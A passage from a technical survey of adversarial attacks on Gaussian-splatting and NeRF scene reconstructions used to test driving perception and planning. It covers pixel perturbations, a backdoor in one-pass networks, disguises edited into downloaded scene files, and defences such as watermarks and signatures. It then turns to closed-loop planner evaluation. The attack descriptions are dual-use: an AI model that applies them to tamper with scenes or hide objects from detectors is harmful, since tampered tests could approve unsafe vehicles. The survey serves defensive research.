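This suggests that fitting protects driving scenes unevenly. A car's cameras photograph the road ahead many times, so a change to one frame would probably disappear there. Fitting probably protects extrapolated views least, because they can depend on surfaces that appear in only one or two frames.

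### Changes in every photograph

An attacker who can alter all the photographs has a better chance, because the changes can all push a patch the same way. Their average is then as large as each change, and fitting removes none of it. Unrelated changes to N photographs partly cancel, and their average is typically 1/√N times as large as a single change, or about a sixth for 35 photographs.

Zeybey, Ergezer and Nguyen (2024), in *Gaussian Splatting Under Attack*, altered each photograph separately. They used photographs of eight objects, such as an apple and a fire hydrant, and attacked CLIP, a network that matches images with text labels. Using CLIP's gradients, they computed a faint pattern for the object in each photograph. They then fitted a Gaussian scene to 35 altered photographs per object and kept six camera positions for testing. The table gives the share of images for which CLIP's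 first choice was correct:

| Images shown to CLIP | Unaltered | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 94.9% | 2.1% |
| Renderings from fitted camera positions | 95.4% | 12.5% |
| Renderings from unseen positions | 91.2% | 35.4% |

The attack weakened somewhat in the reconstruction and further in the unseen views. For the hydrant, CLIP was right in three of the 35 fitted views and in five of the six unseen ones. One explanation is that each pattern suits one camera position. The colours in a Gaussian scene can change with viewing direction, so the scene can reproduce part of the pattern for that camera, but a view between two cameras gets a mixture of their patterns.

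Each object had six unseen views, so one changed answer moves its score by 17 points, which makes the results for individual objects unreliable. The couch was an exception because its photographs showed two couches and the attack altered only one, so CLIP still answered correctly in 80% of fitted views. Zeybey and colleagues call the task object detection, but CLIP only chose a label for each image.

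An attack can survive fitting better if its changes are consistent across camera views. *NeRFail* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) coordinates the changes by attaching them to points on the object's surface and calculating how they would look to each camera. It compares this coordinated attack with an ordinary one that changes each image separately, in four settings that include direct attacks on a classifier and poisoning of the photographs used to fit a NeRF. Against the Inception v3 classifier, the ordinary attack succeeded 59% of the time in one setting and less than 1% in the other three, while the coordinated attack succeeded between 61% and 73% of the time in all four. Against ViT-B/16, a newer design, the ordinary attack again worked in only one setting, while the coordinated attack succeeded at least 97% of the time in every setting.

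These results fit the averaging account well. The coordinated change also persisted when Jiang and colleagues fitted a new NeRF to the altered photographs, so an attacker wouldn't need to know exactly which reconstruction the victim will build.

Success varied between objects and networks, though. In a more elaborate version of the attack, designed to make the change less visible, success ranged from 88% to 100% for a microphone and from 16% to 99% for a ship. For a toy vehicle, the attack fooled ResNet-50 every time, but its success rate against MobileNet v2, a smaller network, fell to 12% in one setting. The images showed single computer-generated objects, the attacker had access to the classifier's gradients, and the experiments used no detector. The results are good evidence that a coordinated change survives reconstruction, but weak evidence about what would happen to a pedestrian detector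 on a busy street.

### Networks that build a scene in one pass

A network that predicts all the Gaussians in one pass doesn't correct them against the photographs, and it often uses very few images. Small changes to those images can also shift its output, much as they shift a classifier's.

Researchers first studied these attacks in one-pass versions of NeRF. Fu, Yuan and colleagues (2023) point out in *NeRFool* that the images for a new scene often come from the internet or outside suppliers. Their attack makes faint changes to the input images to spoil one chosen view of the scene. In *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Generalizable Neural Radiance Fields*, Horváth and Józsa (2023) used both faint changes and visible patches, and could also make the network output a scene of their choice. They suggest that patches could be robust enough for real-world use.

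Qiao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvSplat*, extended these attacks to one-pass Gaussian networks. They gave three networks two images of a scene, with each pixel value changed by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, an almost invisible change. Their main attacks require no knowledge of a network's internals, only running it many times and seeing the results. The attacks made some renderings unrecognisable. On one of two datasets, they raised LPIPS between the renderings and the true images by 107% to 233%, depending on the network and the version of the attack.

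According to Qiao and colleagues, random noise has little effect on these networks, and an attack tailored to one network barely affects another. An attacker would therefore need to run the victim's network or an identical copy.

Their results also show that PSNR can improve when renderings get worse. In one scene, doubling the permitted change raised PSNR from 4.4 to 7.2 dB, while LPIPS correctly got worse. PSNR rose only because the renderings had turned almost white and the real images also contained many nearly white pixels.

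*AdvSplat* includes no test on a detector. A detector would fail on a white frame, but an engineer would notice the problem immediately. An attack that removed one pedestrian and left the rest of the street intact would be much harder to notice. *AdvSplat* doesn't show that such an attack is possible, because its attacks are designed only to maximize damage to the whole image. The targeted results from Horváth and Józsa make it more plausible, at least for the older NeRF networks.

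Attackers can also target the one-pass network. *GhostSplat* (2026) concerns backdoors that stay inactive until a trigger appears in the input images, then change the content of the scene consistently across views. Comparing the views would reveal little, because they would all show the same false object.

### Colour that depends on the viewing direction

The remaining attacks exploit the way a Gaussian scene stores colour. To reproduce reflections, each blob has a small set of numbers from which the renderer calculates its colour for the current viewing direction d:

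colour(d) = k₁ · Y₁(d) + k₂ · Y₂(d) + … + k₉ · Y₉(d)

The functions Y₁ to Y₉ are spherical harmonics, fixed smooth patterns on a sphere. Y₁ is the same in every direction, the next three change slowly from one side of the sphere to the other, and the last five change faster. The scene file stores only the coefficients k, nine each for red, green and blue, so 27 per blob. A lower setting stores four per colour, and the lowest stores one, which gives the blob the same colour from every direction.

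Suppose a blob's brightness is 0.4 + 0.3 · cos θ, where θ is the angle at the blob between straight up and the direction to the camera. The brightness is 0.7 from directly above, 0.55 at θ = 60° and 0.4 from the side. Because it changes gradually, a colour chosen for one viewing angle tends to affect the colour at nearby angles too.

The format does not require these coefficients to describe real reflections. Hull, Yang and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *3D Gaussian Splat Vulnerabilities* with a computer-generated car seen from 210 positions. The car had a road texture in 80 overhead images, a stop-sign texture in 20 images from behind, and its normal paint in the other 110. This attack works through the input images, but the 80 overhead images agreed with each other, so fitting preserved the disguise. The detector YOLOv8 found the car in 80 of the 110 normal views and missed it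 in 78 of the 80 overhead views.

The same paper describes a second attack, which changes the Gaussians in the file directly. It assumes full access to the detector, Faster R-CNN, and uses the detector's gradients to adjust the colours of one object for chosen viewpoints. The detector then classified a car as a person with more than 70% confidence, and a stop sign as a television, a train or a bird. The paper presents these as individual demonstrations and reports no overall success rate. An attacker is also unlikely to have full access to a driving company's detector.

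### A disguise in a downloaded scene

In *ComplicitSplat* (2025, since revised), Hull, Yang and colleagues assume a much weaker attacker, who has a downloaded scene file but neither the original photographs nor any knowledge of the detector. This is realistic because websites offer Gaussian scenes for download, often without the photographs.

The attacker uses an image generator to change how an object looks from chosen angles, then retrains the reconstructed scene to match the altered images. Retraining has to balance adding the disguise to the chosen views against keeping all other views unchanged. Someone who inspects a disguised car from street level may therefore see a normal car, while a camera above it records what looks like a patch of grass.

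Hull and colleagues applied the attack to computer-generated scenes, to scenes they reconstructed from their own photographs, and to public scene files. Their main measurements cover a car seen from above and a stop sign seen from the front. They tested six detectors: four versions of YOLO (3, 5, 8 and 11), Faster R-CNN and DETR. The attack success rate counts only views in which the detector found the undisguised object:

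| Disguise | Successful views, all detectors | Attack success rate | Lowest detector | Highest detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car as grass | 333 of 509 | 65.4% | 42.9% (YOLOv3) | 98.0% (YOLOv8) |
| Car as road | 258 of 509 | 50.7% | 11.1% (YOLOv3) | 100% (YOLOv8) |
| Stop sign as clock | 414 of 707 | 58.6% | 48.0% (YOLOv3) | 83.8% (Faster R-CNN) |
| Stop sign as football | 285 of 707 | 40.3% | 19.5% (YOLOv3) | 51.8% (YOLOv11) |

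In a separate comparison, the clock disguise cut the stop sign's detection rate, averaged over the six detectors, from 82.5% to 26.3%. This fall is steeper than the 58.6% success rate would suggest, so neither figure should be used to calculate the other.

The differences between detectors matter more than the averages. The road disguise hid the car from YOLOv8 in all 50 views where YOLOv8 had detected the clean car, but from YOLOv3 in only one in nine of the 126 views where YOLOv3 had detected it. However, an overhead car was evidently hard for YOLOv8 to detect even without a disguise, so many of its 50 detections may have been only just above the threshold. The earlier figure of 78 misses in 80 overhead views probably includes some that would have happened without the disguise.

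Pooling the views also gives more weight to detectors that found the clean object more often. For the car disguised as road, the six separate success rates average 59%, but the pooled rate is 51% because YOLOv3 and YOLOv5, which resisted this disguise best, contributed almost half of the views.

This weighting also affects the explanation for why grass worked better than road. Hull and colleagues attribute the difference to contrast, since a grey road texture leaves more of the car's outline visible. But road had the higher success rate for three of the six detectors (YOLOv8, YOLOv11 and Faster R-CNN), so contrast may explain the results for some detectors but not all.

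The disguise worked best in the views the attacker had edited, where it deceived each detector in 93% to 100% of cases, almost as often as the edited images did before they became part of the scene. It usually succeeded less often in the test views, similar to the drop from fitted to unseen views in the CLIP experiment. Distance mattered less, with the grass disguise lowering average precision by 0.19 to 0.30 at every average camera height from 12 to 30 metres above the car.

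### Concealment and strength

It would be natural to assume that the attack depends on directional colour. To test this, Hull and colleagues repeated the grass disguise with fewer spherical harmonics, down to a single colour per blob. Each cell gives average precision for the disguised car in the attacked views:

| Detector | Clean car | Nine coefficients | Four | One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
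| YOLOv8 | 0.31 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| YOLOv11 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| DETR | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.20 |

Only DETR recovered noticeably, and it still scored well below its clean score. Reducing the number of coefficients is therefore not a reliable defence. Even if each blob has a single colour, the blobs can hide a car from an overhead camera as long as enough grass-coloured ones are visible from above.

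Hull and colleagues conclude that directional colour mainly provides concealment. It lets a surface look like grass from above and like car paint from the side. The reasoning is sound, but this experiment measured only the attacked views. Comparing the ordinary views at each setting would show how much concealment is lost when every blob has a single colour.

In another experiment, the researchers left ordinary views out of the training, and the disguise spread to neighbouring angles. For a horse disguised as a zebra, LPIPS between the original and altered scenes just outside the target region was 0.363 without those views and 0.065 with them.

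Even the full attack leaves traces in the ordinary views, whose PSNR against the original scene was 31.5 dB for the stop sign and only 26.1 dB for the car. Someone with the original file might see the difference by comparing the two versions, but someone who had downloaded only the altered one couldn't make that comparison.

### How far the results apply to driving

The tampering in *ComplicitSplat* is entirely digital. Hull and colleagues explicitly exclude printed objects photographed by a real camera, and a painted stop sign can't look like a stop sign from one side and a clock from another. The attack therefore threatens tests and training data that use the altered scene, not real signs on the road.

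Neighbouring views also resemble each other, so 509 views contain much less information than 509 independent trials. For the car disguised as grass, the published 95% confidence interval is 61.3% to 69.6%. Hull and colleagues warn that such intervals are probably too narrow. Testing more cars, signs and streets would be more useful than adding views of the same ones.

The effect seems smaller in a scene reconstructed from real photographs. For a blue car seen from above, average precision over the six detectors fell from 0.55 to 0.35. For the computer-generated car, it fell from 0.53 to 0.29 with the road disguise and to 0.20 with the grass disguise. Different cars and photographs may explain part of this difference. The overhead view is also more relevant to a drone than to a road vehicle, and the detector measurements include no pedestrians.

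*AdvMTO* (2026) is closer to driving because it concerns attacks on 3D detectors that combine cameras with lidar. It uses Gaussian splatting to create camera and lidar views of one adversarial object that are consistent across current and earlier frames. This consistency would make a detector's memory of earlier frames less of a safeguard.

Tampering with a test scene would most obviously make a good detector look bad, but it could be more dangerous if it hid a detector's weaknesses. If someone made every pedestrian in a test scene unusually easy to detect, the company might approve a detector that misses people on real roads. These experiments all tested attacks meant to make a network fail, so they don't show how well an attack could hide its weaknesses.

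### Two defences that mostly failed

Hull and colleagues tested two defences against the disguise. *DefenseSplat* (2026) filters fine detail out of the images before fitting a scene. *DEGauss* (2025) slightly alters a clean scene before its release so that generative editing works less well on it. Neither team had released its code, so Hull's group rebuilt both defences and checked them against the published results.

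The main measure is the share of lost detections that the defence restored:

recovery = (defended − attacked) / (clean − attacked)

A value of 100% means that detection returned to its original level, and a negative value means that the defence made it worse. The table gives detection rates averaged over the six detectors:

| Disguise | Clean | Attacked | With DefenseSplat | With DEGauss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
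| Car as grass | 52.8% | 24.8% | 13.2% | 0.1% |
| Car as road | 52.8% | 28.7% | 31.2% | 3.6% |
| Stop sign as clock | 82.5% | 26.3% | 32.7% | 42.6% |
| Stop sign as ball | 82.5% | 28.8% | 46.7% | 57.1% |
| Chair as floor | 82.4% | 10.5% | 12.8% | 13.6% |
| Horse as zebra | 64.4% | 34.6% | 32.6% | 42.9% |

Overall, DefenseSplat restored 6.1% of the lost detections and DEGauss restored 2.5%. Detection was worse with the defence than without it in four of the twelve combinations.

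The overall figure for DEGauss combines very different results. DEGauss recovered 53% of the loss for the stop sign disguised as a ball, but detection of the car almost disappeared. Its changes may have damaged the car's appearance, or the attack may have responded to them unexpectedly. Running the detectors on a protected, unattacked car would show which explanation is right.

DefenseSplat's poor result is less surprising because it was a response to attacks that add fine patterns to photographs to make fitting slower and use more memory. *Spectral Defense Against Resource-Targeting Attack in 3D Gaussian Splatting* (2026) also addresses attacks on computing resources. But when a car is disguised as grass or asphalt, much of the deception lies in broad areas of colour that remain after filtering. The victim in this scenario also has no clean photographs, so Hull's group had to apply the filter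 to renderings of the altered scene, which already showed the disguise.

### Watermarks and provenance checks

Most other work on protecting scene files concerns copyright. *Intellectual Property Protection for 3D Gaussian Splatting Assets* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2026) lists 24 methods. Thirteen add a watermark that identifies the owner, eight hide other information in the scene, and two are designed to prevent generative editing. Only one, GS-Checker, is meant to show which parts of a scene someone has changed.

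A test engineer usually can't use a watermark to check whether a scene has been altered. Copyright owners want their mark to survive editing, so that they can recognise a stolen scene after someone has changed it. The engineer can learn from a surviving mark who made the original scene, but not whether a stop sign in it has changed since.

*RDSplat* (Zhao and Gong, 2025) reports that existing watermarks for Gaussian scenes fail under editing with diffusion models, the general kind of editing that *ComplicitSplat* relies on. Its own 100-bit watermark kept about 70% of its bits correct after such edits. Random guessing would get 50% right on average and would match 70 or more bits only about once in 25,000 attempts, so the owner could probably still be identified. However, a watermark that withstands editing better also reveals less about tampering.

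How well a mark protects a scene also depends on where the method stores it. *NGS-Marker* (2026) points out that some methods protect only the rendered images, so someone can still misuse the Gaussians in the file. It also criticises earlier work for not thoroughly examining what happens when someone inserts part of a marked scene into another. Driving simulations often do this legitimately, by adding a car from one source to a street from another. Zhao and colleagues warn that an attacker can remove marks stored in extra attributes without making the scene look worse.

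*Splats in Splats++* (2026) instead hides an entire second scene in the directional colours and opacities of an ordinary scene file. The owner can recover the hidden scene with a private key, and normal rendering stays the same. This helps prove ownership, but it also shows how much information a scene file can contain without an ordinary user noticing.

Deng, Nakra and Wu (2026) argue in *Position* that watermark developers should state exactly what they want to protect and what an attacker can do. For driving tests, the aim would be to detect any unauthorised change, including one visible only from a single angle.

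A digital signature suits this aim better than a watermark. The publisher calculates a short fingerprint of the file, called a cryptographic hash, and signs it with a private key. Changing even one colour coefficient gives a different fingerprint, so the signature no longer matches. The check is quick and works equally well for disguises nobody has thought of yet. It would have exposed the altered files in *ComplicitSplat* if the publisher had signed the originals and the user had checked the signature.

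A signature shows only that the file hasn't changed since the publisher signed it. It can't reveal earlier tampering with the photographs, and legitimate changes, such as compressing or repairing the file or adding a car to the scene, also invalidate it. A company would therefore have to sign each new version and record which files and photographs went into it. For scenes built from its own recordings, it could start by signing the camera images in the vehicle.

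Files without a signature need other checks. If the original photographs are available, an engineer can render the same views and compare them, but this would miss a disguise visible only from an angle the photographs don't cover, such as the next lane. An engineer can also look for matte surfaces, such as road signs, whose colour changes strongly with viewing direction. This would produce false alarms, because untampered reconstructions also vary colour with direction to compensate for errors in shape. If the detector misses a flagged sign, it would still be worth viewing the sign from several angles before blaming the detector.

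## From perception errors to driving decisions

Most of the tests so far measured only the detector's output, but the danger depends on what the car does next. Recall counts every missed object equally, but when a car is driving forward, missing a parked car behind it changes nothing, while missing a pedestrian ahead may mean the car doesn't brake.

How long the detector misses an object also matters. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s when a pedestrian steps into the road 25 m ahead. The software needs 0.5 s to react once the detector finds the pedestrian, and the brakes slow the car by 6 m/s every second. If the detector finds the pedestrian immediately, the car needs about 13 m to stop. If it misses the pedestrian for the first second, the car still stops with less than 2 m to spare. If the miss lasts 1.5 s, the car hits the pedestrian at about 6 m/s.

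### Recorded frames and closed loops

In an open-loop test, a planner receives recorded frames and outputs a path, which researchers compare with the path the human driver took. The car never follows the planner's path, so every new frame shows the street from where the human drove. If the planner steers 10 cm too far left each time, the errors don't accumulate. In a closed-loop test, the car follows the planner's path, so these errors can add up. *MORE* (2026) describes this difference between two benchmarks. NAVSIM scores each plan separately, while HUGSIM, a simulator built on 3DGS, carries out the plan and renders the next images from the car's new position.

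Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Lao Siji*, compared planners on NAVSIM and on three closed-loop simulators that render reconstructed streets. Lao Siji is their own planner, which they adapted from comma.ai's openpilot. The NAVSIM score, EPDMS, combines collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort:

| Planner | NAVSIM (0–100) | AlpaSim (0–1) | HUGSIM (0–1) | Odyssey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
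| UniAD | – | 0.119 | 0.327 | 4.6 |
| AutoVLA | 89.2 | 0.185 | 0.280 | 13.6 |
| DrivoR | 90.1 | 0.349 | 0.322 | 24.4 |
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 0.331 | 0.461 | 36.2 |
| py123d_garage | 88.6 | 0.774 | 0.457 | 55.2 |
| Lao Siji | 88.7 | 0.907 | 0.460 | 49.4 |

WA-JEPA had the best score on recorded frames, but Lao Siji scored almost three times as high as WA-JEPA in AlpaSim. The AlpaSim comparison favours the last two planners because both trained on scenes from the dataset behind the test. Gao's group also used the test scenes to choose between versions of Lao Siji. The gap between WA-JEPA and Lao Siji also depends on the closed-loop simulator, since it is large in AlpaSim but very small in HUGSIM.

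Collision counts alone can make a poor planner look safe. The unmodified openpilot had the best no-collision score in HUGSIM, 0.819, but it often stalled and completed only 22% of the route. HUGSIM multiplies its driving score by route completion, which gave openpilot a final score of 0.182.

### When a worse view leads to a worse view

Rendered worlds add a feedback loop that real roads don't have. A perception error shifts the car slightly off the recorded path. The reconstruction usually renders worse from there, so the next perception error is larger and shifts the car further. A simple recursion describes this:

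offset(t+1) = (r + k) · offset(t) + c

The offset is the car's sideways distance from the recorded path. r is the share of it left after the planner steers back, k is the added effect of worse rendering, and c is the new error at each step. The following numbers are invented, with r = 0.8, c = 0.05 m and a start on the recorded path:

| k | After 10 steps | After 20 steps | After 30 steps | In the long run |
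|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 m | 0.25 m | 0.25 m | 0.25 m |
| 0.10 | 0.33 m | 0.44 m | 0.48 m | 0.50 m |
| 0.25 | 0.63 m | 1.65 m | 3.32 m | Grows without limit |

As long as r + k is below 1, the offset settles at c / (1 − r − k). In the last row the sum is 1.05, so the car leaves its lane, although the same planner would stay within 25 cm of the path if rendering didn't get worse. After ten steps the difference is still modest, so a short test could miss it.

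The same k harms a weak planner more than a strong one. With k = 0.1, the final offset doubles for the planner above, but rises only from 0.10 m to 0.125 m for one that leaves half of each offset uncorrected (r = 0.5). Rendering defects could therefore exaggerate the difference between two planners even when the simulator ranks them correctly.

Real feedback is less regular than this. Some errors push the car back towards the path, and image quality may stay good until the car is half a metre off the path, then drop abruptly. Some of the error would also come from the unfamiliar viewpoint itself, as in the sideways-shift tests of detectors.

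A similar loop can occur in the direction of travel. A planner that brakes late gets very close to the object ahead, where rendering quality drops. *NeuroNCAP* (Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues, 2024) reports visible artifacts on very close objects in its NeRF-based simulator, which stages near-crashes. The planner UniAD detected oncoming cars 97% of the time at 15–25 m but only 83% at 5–15 m, although closer objects are normally easier to detect. The drop may be due to artifacts or to the car no longer fitting in one camera's view. The detection rate of a second planner, VAD, hardly changed (97% and 96%).

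Generative world models aren't tied to a recorded path, but their images can get worse with each frame they generate. In the recursion, c would then grow over time. With r = 0.8 and k = 0, if c rose from 0.05 m to 0.10 m and stayed there, the offset would settle at 0.5 m. If c kept rising, the offset would too. Worsening images may have contributed to the planner's early crashes in the WorldLens test.

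### How far cars stray from the path

The detector tests covered sideways shifts of up to 3 m, but planners can stray much further. *FlashDrive* (2026), which presents a way to speed up driving models, reports that the original model strayed up to 20.0 m from the recorded path on 100 AlpaSim clips. The AlpaSim scoring that Gao and colleagues used limits the problem by giving a run zero if the car leaves the route corridor by 4 m or more.

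Their failure counts are consistent with a growing offset. For five planners with no closed-loop training, leaving the road or the route caused 52% to 68% of the zero scores, and front collisions caused 15% to 25%. These counts are weak evidence of rendering feedback, though, because a planner can also leave the route if it can't turn at a junction, as was the case with openpilot.

Retraining gives better evidence. After Gao's group trained openpilot on human driving, it still left the road or route in 56 of 433 test scenes. They then let it drive in reconstructed scenes and trained it to steer back from the positions it reached, and the number fell to 16. The vision network stayed frozen throughout, so its features must have contained enough information to steer back, even in rendered views away from the path. For those views, the planner's missing skill (a high r) seems to have mattered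 more than ruined images. However, the retrained layers could also have learned to infer the offset from artifacts, as comma.ai's early policies did.

Developers can also try to lower k by improving the renderer. Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2024) found in *HUGSIM* that wrongly shaped road surfaces bend lane markings when the car moves sideways, so they require nearby road Gaussians to lie at almost the same height. On four nuScenes sequences, this lowered PSNR on interpolated views of the road from 28.03 to 27.44 dB but improved the kernel inception distance (KID) on shifted views from 0.249 to 0.196. Choosing the renderer by its PSNR near the path would therefore have favored the version that is worse for closed-loop tests.

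### Pseudo-Simulation

*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) tests one cycle of the loop without running a full simulation. In stage 1, a planner receives real images and outputs a 4-second plan, which software carries out on a simplified map. In stage 2, the planner receives images rendered in advance from positions around the human driver's location at the end of those four seconds, up to 2 m to either side. Positions closest to where the planner's plan ended get the most weight. The final score is the product of the two stage scores.

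The method tests whether a planner recovers from a displacement. It can't reveal a feedback loop in which the offset keeps growing, because the planner's response to one rendered view doesn't determine the next view.

Across 83 planners, the two-stage scores correlated better with full closed-loop simulation than one-stage scores did (R² of 0.8 against 0.7). This supports the two-stage design, but it doesn't test the rendering, because the planners received true object positions and maps instead of images.

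To check the images, Cao and colleagues used LTF, a camera-based planner that had trained only on real data. It also outputs a map of its surroundings, which they scored by its overlap with the true one:

| Images | Perception (mean overlap) | Planning (EPDMS) |
|---|---|---|
| Real, stage 1 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| Rendered, stage 1 | 37.6 | 61.0 |
| Rendered, stage 2 | 36.9 | 44.2 |

Replacing real images with rendered ones lowered the perception score by 18% but the planning score by only 2%. Moving the car then lowered the perception score by 2% and the planning score by 28%. Cao and colleagues conclude that most of the planning loss comes from the planner's sensitivity to unfamiliar situations, not from perception errors caused by rendering artifacts.

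### Does the planner explain the loss?

Their argument uses the perception score in two conflicting ways. They say planning survived the first drop because mean overlap doesn't directly reflect the errors that matter to a planner, but then treat the small second drop as a sign that perception wasn't the problem. If the score can fall without harming the plan, it might also stay steady while a few important errors ruin the plan. For example, a lane edge that bends by half a metre just ahead of the car covers so little of the map that it would barely change the mean overlap.

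The table also has no results for real images from the stage 2 positions. The 1.3-point drop in planning score from rendering applies to the recorded path, where artifacts are usually mildest. If rendering caused the same drop at the shifted positions, the shift itself would account for 16.8 of the 18.1 points lost overall. But the feedback loop depends on rendering causing a larger drop away from the path, which this experiment can't measure.

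LTF's planning may be stable in stage 1 partly because it doesn't use its images enough. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), which describes a later version of py123d_garage, explains that planners often learn to continue at their current speed because that matches most human driving. Such a planner brakes too late when the car ahead slows down, but it could still produce a good plan from poor images on an uneventful road.

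Other planners on the same benchmark provide a better test. Each cell gives the score in stage 1 and then in stage 2:

| Planner | Input | Staying on the road | Time to collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ego-history network | Its own motion, no images | 55.7 → 51.9 | 92.2 → 75.0 |
| LTF | Cameras | 79.5 → 70.2 | 95.1 → 75.6 |
| DrivoR | Cameras | 98.2 → 91.6 | 98.6 → 90.5 |
| PDM-Closed | True objects and map | 98.8 → 90.6 | 93.5 → 86.6 |

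PDM-Closed lost 8 and 7 points without using any images, so stage 2 is harder even with perfect perception. LTF lost only slightly more on staying on the road, but almost three times as much on time to collision. DrivoR also received rendered images, but its losses were close to those of PDM-Closed. The images therefore seem to contain enough information for a better planner, which supports Cao and colleagues' conclusion. These results don't show whether LTF failed because it plans badly from unusual positions or because its perception is less robust to artifacts.

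Their inference is probably right for road layout and vehicles within about 2 m of the recorded path. It may not hold for pedestrians, whom the perception score excludes, or for poor reconstructions, which Cao's group discarded before the test.

Some streets in the data have recordings from more than one drive, which could supply the missing real images. Researchers could reconstruct a street from one drive, render it from the camera positions of another drive in the next lane, and run LTF on the real and rendered images. Traffic would differ between the drives, so the test would work better for road layout than for collisions.

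### What closed-loop simulators reveal about planners

NeuroNCAP also separates perception from planning, using a much simpler planner for comparison. Ljungbergh and colleagues edited 14 nuScenes sequences so that the car would crash after about four seconds if it kept its speed and steering. They ran each scenario 100 times. The comparison planner uses UniAD's detections and brakes for any object that is in a corridor ahead and less than two seconds away. The table gives the share of runs that ended in a collision:

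| Planner | Stationary car | Oncoming car | Crossing car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple braking rule | 9.6% | 100% | 100% |
| UniAD, direct output | 87.8% | 98.4% | 79.6% |
| UniAD, with collision-avoidance step | 34.8% | 92.4% | 78.8% |

UniAD's detections were good enough for a simple braking rule to avoid nine in ten crashes with a stationary car. Missed detections are therefore unlikely to explain why UniAD's direct output hit the car in most runs. The comparison is imperfect because braking changes the images UniAD receives afterwards. In the other two scenarios the braking rule always crashed, so it can't show whether missed detections caused the direct output's crashes there.

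Ljungbergh and colleagues left pedestrians out of the crash scenarios because the simulator's pedestrians would be rigid. Their results therefore provide little evidence of how a planner would respond to a person whose legs the renderer had blurred.

HUGSIM offers over 400 scenarios from four datasets, some with vehicles programmed to try to hit the tested car. It treats moving objects as rigid. Zhou and colleagues found that planners kept predicting free road ahead even when the images showed an obstacle, which they attribute to the lack of collisions in the training data. They also saw planners detect a vehicle ahead but swerve only at the last moment.

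According to *OpenLongTail* (2026), NVIDIA's open-source simulator AlpaSim checks for events such as collisions and leaving the road using a ground mesh and map layers that are separate from the rendered images. This keeps the scoring stable when the images are poor. But if the road edge in the image doesn't match the one in the geometry, the planner can follow the edge in the image and still fail.

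Some closed-loop failures come from planning and control rather than from perception or rendering. When Gao's group passed their planner's raw output to AlpaSim's controller, the car spun in 32 of 433 scenes. The plan required more braking than the car could deliver, and the controller steered to compensate. A count of failures would include these spins along with any failures caused by missed objects.

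### Checks against real driving

Developers usually validate these simulators by comparing a planner's outputs on real and rendered images from the recorded path. In NeuroNCAP, UniAD's detection score, excluding pedestrians, was 49.0 on real images and 48.9 on rendered ones, while VAD's fell from 44.9 to 41.3. VAD's average distance from the human path over three seconds rose from 1.01 to 1.16 m. *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) also finds similar open-loop results on real and 3DGS images, and takes this as confirmation that the simulator is faithful. But in closed loop, the prediction error grew much larger over longer horizons, and the open-loop match can't show how much of that growth would also occur on a real road.

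*DecoupleGS* compares four simulators in this way, using UniAD:

| Images | Average distance from reference path | Minimum time to collision |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.76 m | 3.5 s |
| DecoupleGS | 0.82 m | 3.3 s |
| HUGSIM | 0.94 m | 2.8 s |
| OASim | 1.02 m | 2.9 s |
| RealEngine | 1.15 m | 2.4 s |

DecoupleGS comes closest to the real images on both measures, although its developers ran the comparison. They also report that UniAD drives better in closed loop in their simulator, with a driving score of 0.884 against 0.748 in OASim and 0.682 in RealEngine. The higher score doesn't show that DecoupleGS is more accurate, because there is no score from real driving to compare it with. A good simulator should reproduce the planner's real performance, including its crashes, but a simulator that makes driving too easy would also produce a high score.

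NVIDIA makes the strongest claim about real driving. It says that adding AlpaSim runs to an evaluation reduces the variance of important real-world metrics by up to 83%. A common way to achieve this is to use simulated results to predict part of the variation in real ones. If the correlation between the two is ρ and simulated runs are plentiful, the variance that remains is

remaining share = 1 − ρ²

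If NVIDIA used this method, an 83% reduction would require a correlation of about 0.91, and a company would need only about a sixth as many real runs for the same precision. But "up to" describes the best case, and the figure comes from NVIDIA, which develops the simulator. Simulated and real results can also correlate perfectly despite a large consistent error, for example if every planner crashed three times as often in simulation as on the road.

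Cao and colleagues say they don't claim a correlation between their scores and real-world driving. Engineers could check for one directly on a test track by driving a car towards a dummy pedestrian at several speeds, reconstructing the track from one of the recordings, and repeating the runs in simulation with the same software. Comparing when the car first brakes and how far from the dummy it stops would be more informative than counting crashes, because the simulated car could brake half a second late in every run and still never hit the dummy.

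## Telling an image defect from a weakness of the detector

Engineers can collect failures on synthetic images faster than they can inspect them. They let an optimiser change the viewpoint, weather or events until the perception model makes a mistake, which takes less computing time than testing random scenes. But the optimiser counts a mistake the same way whether it was caused by a flaw in the image or a weakness in the model.

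Let w(v) be the model's loss (a number that is high when its answer is wrong) on a real photograph from viewpoint v. Let e(v) be the extra loss that rendering errors cause there. The optimiser can only measure the sum:

rendered loss(v) = w(v) + e(v)

If w and e vary independently and follow normal distributions, rendering errors account on average for this share of the excess loss at the selected viewpoint:

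share = var(e) / (var(w) + var(e))

If their variances are equal, rendering error and detector weakness each make up half of the total on average. A longer search finds viewpoints with a higher total, and both parts tend to grow with it. More searching therefore finds worse rendering errors instead of filtering them out.

### Searching for bad viewpoints and rare events

Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2022), in *ViewFool*, faced this problem when they searched NeRFs for viewpoints that mislead image classifiers. They fitted a NeRF to each of 100 computer-made 3D objects and let the search shift and rotate the camera. At the worst viewpoint, they ran the classifier on the NeRF rendering and on an image of the original 3D object. The table gives the share of objects it got wrong:

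| Camera movement | Classifier | NeRF rendering | Original object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | ResNet-50 | 67% | 46% |
| Shift | ViT-B/16 | 59% | 32% |
| Rotation | ResNet-50 | 96% | 92% |
| Rotation | ViT-B/16 | 91% | 85% |
| Both | ResNet-50 | 98% | 91% |
| Both | ViT-B/16 | 92% | 88% |

With 100 objects, each percentage point is one object. When the camera only shifted, ResNet-50 made 67 mistakes. At least 21 of them did not occur with the original object, so the NeRF contributed to at least 31% of the mistakes. The difference was smaller with rotation, probably because rotation can turn an object to an angle that is hard to recognise in any image.

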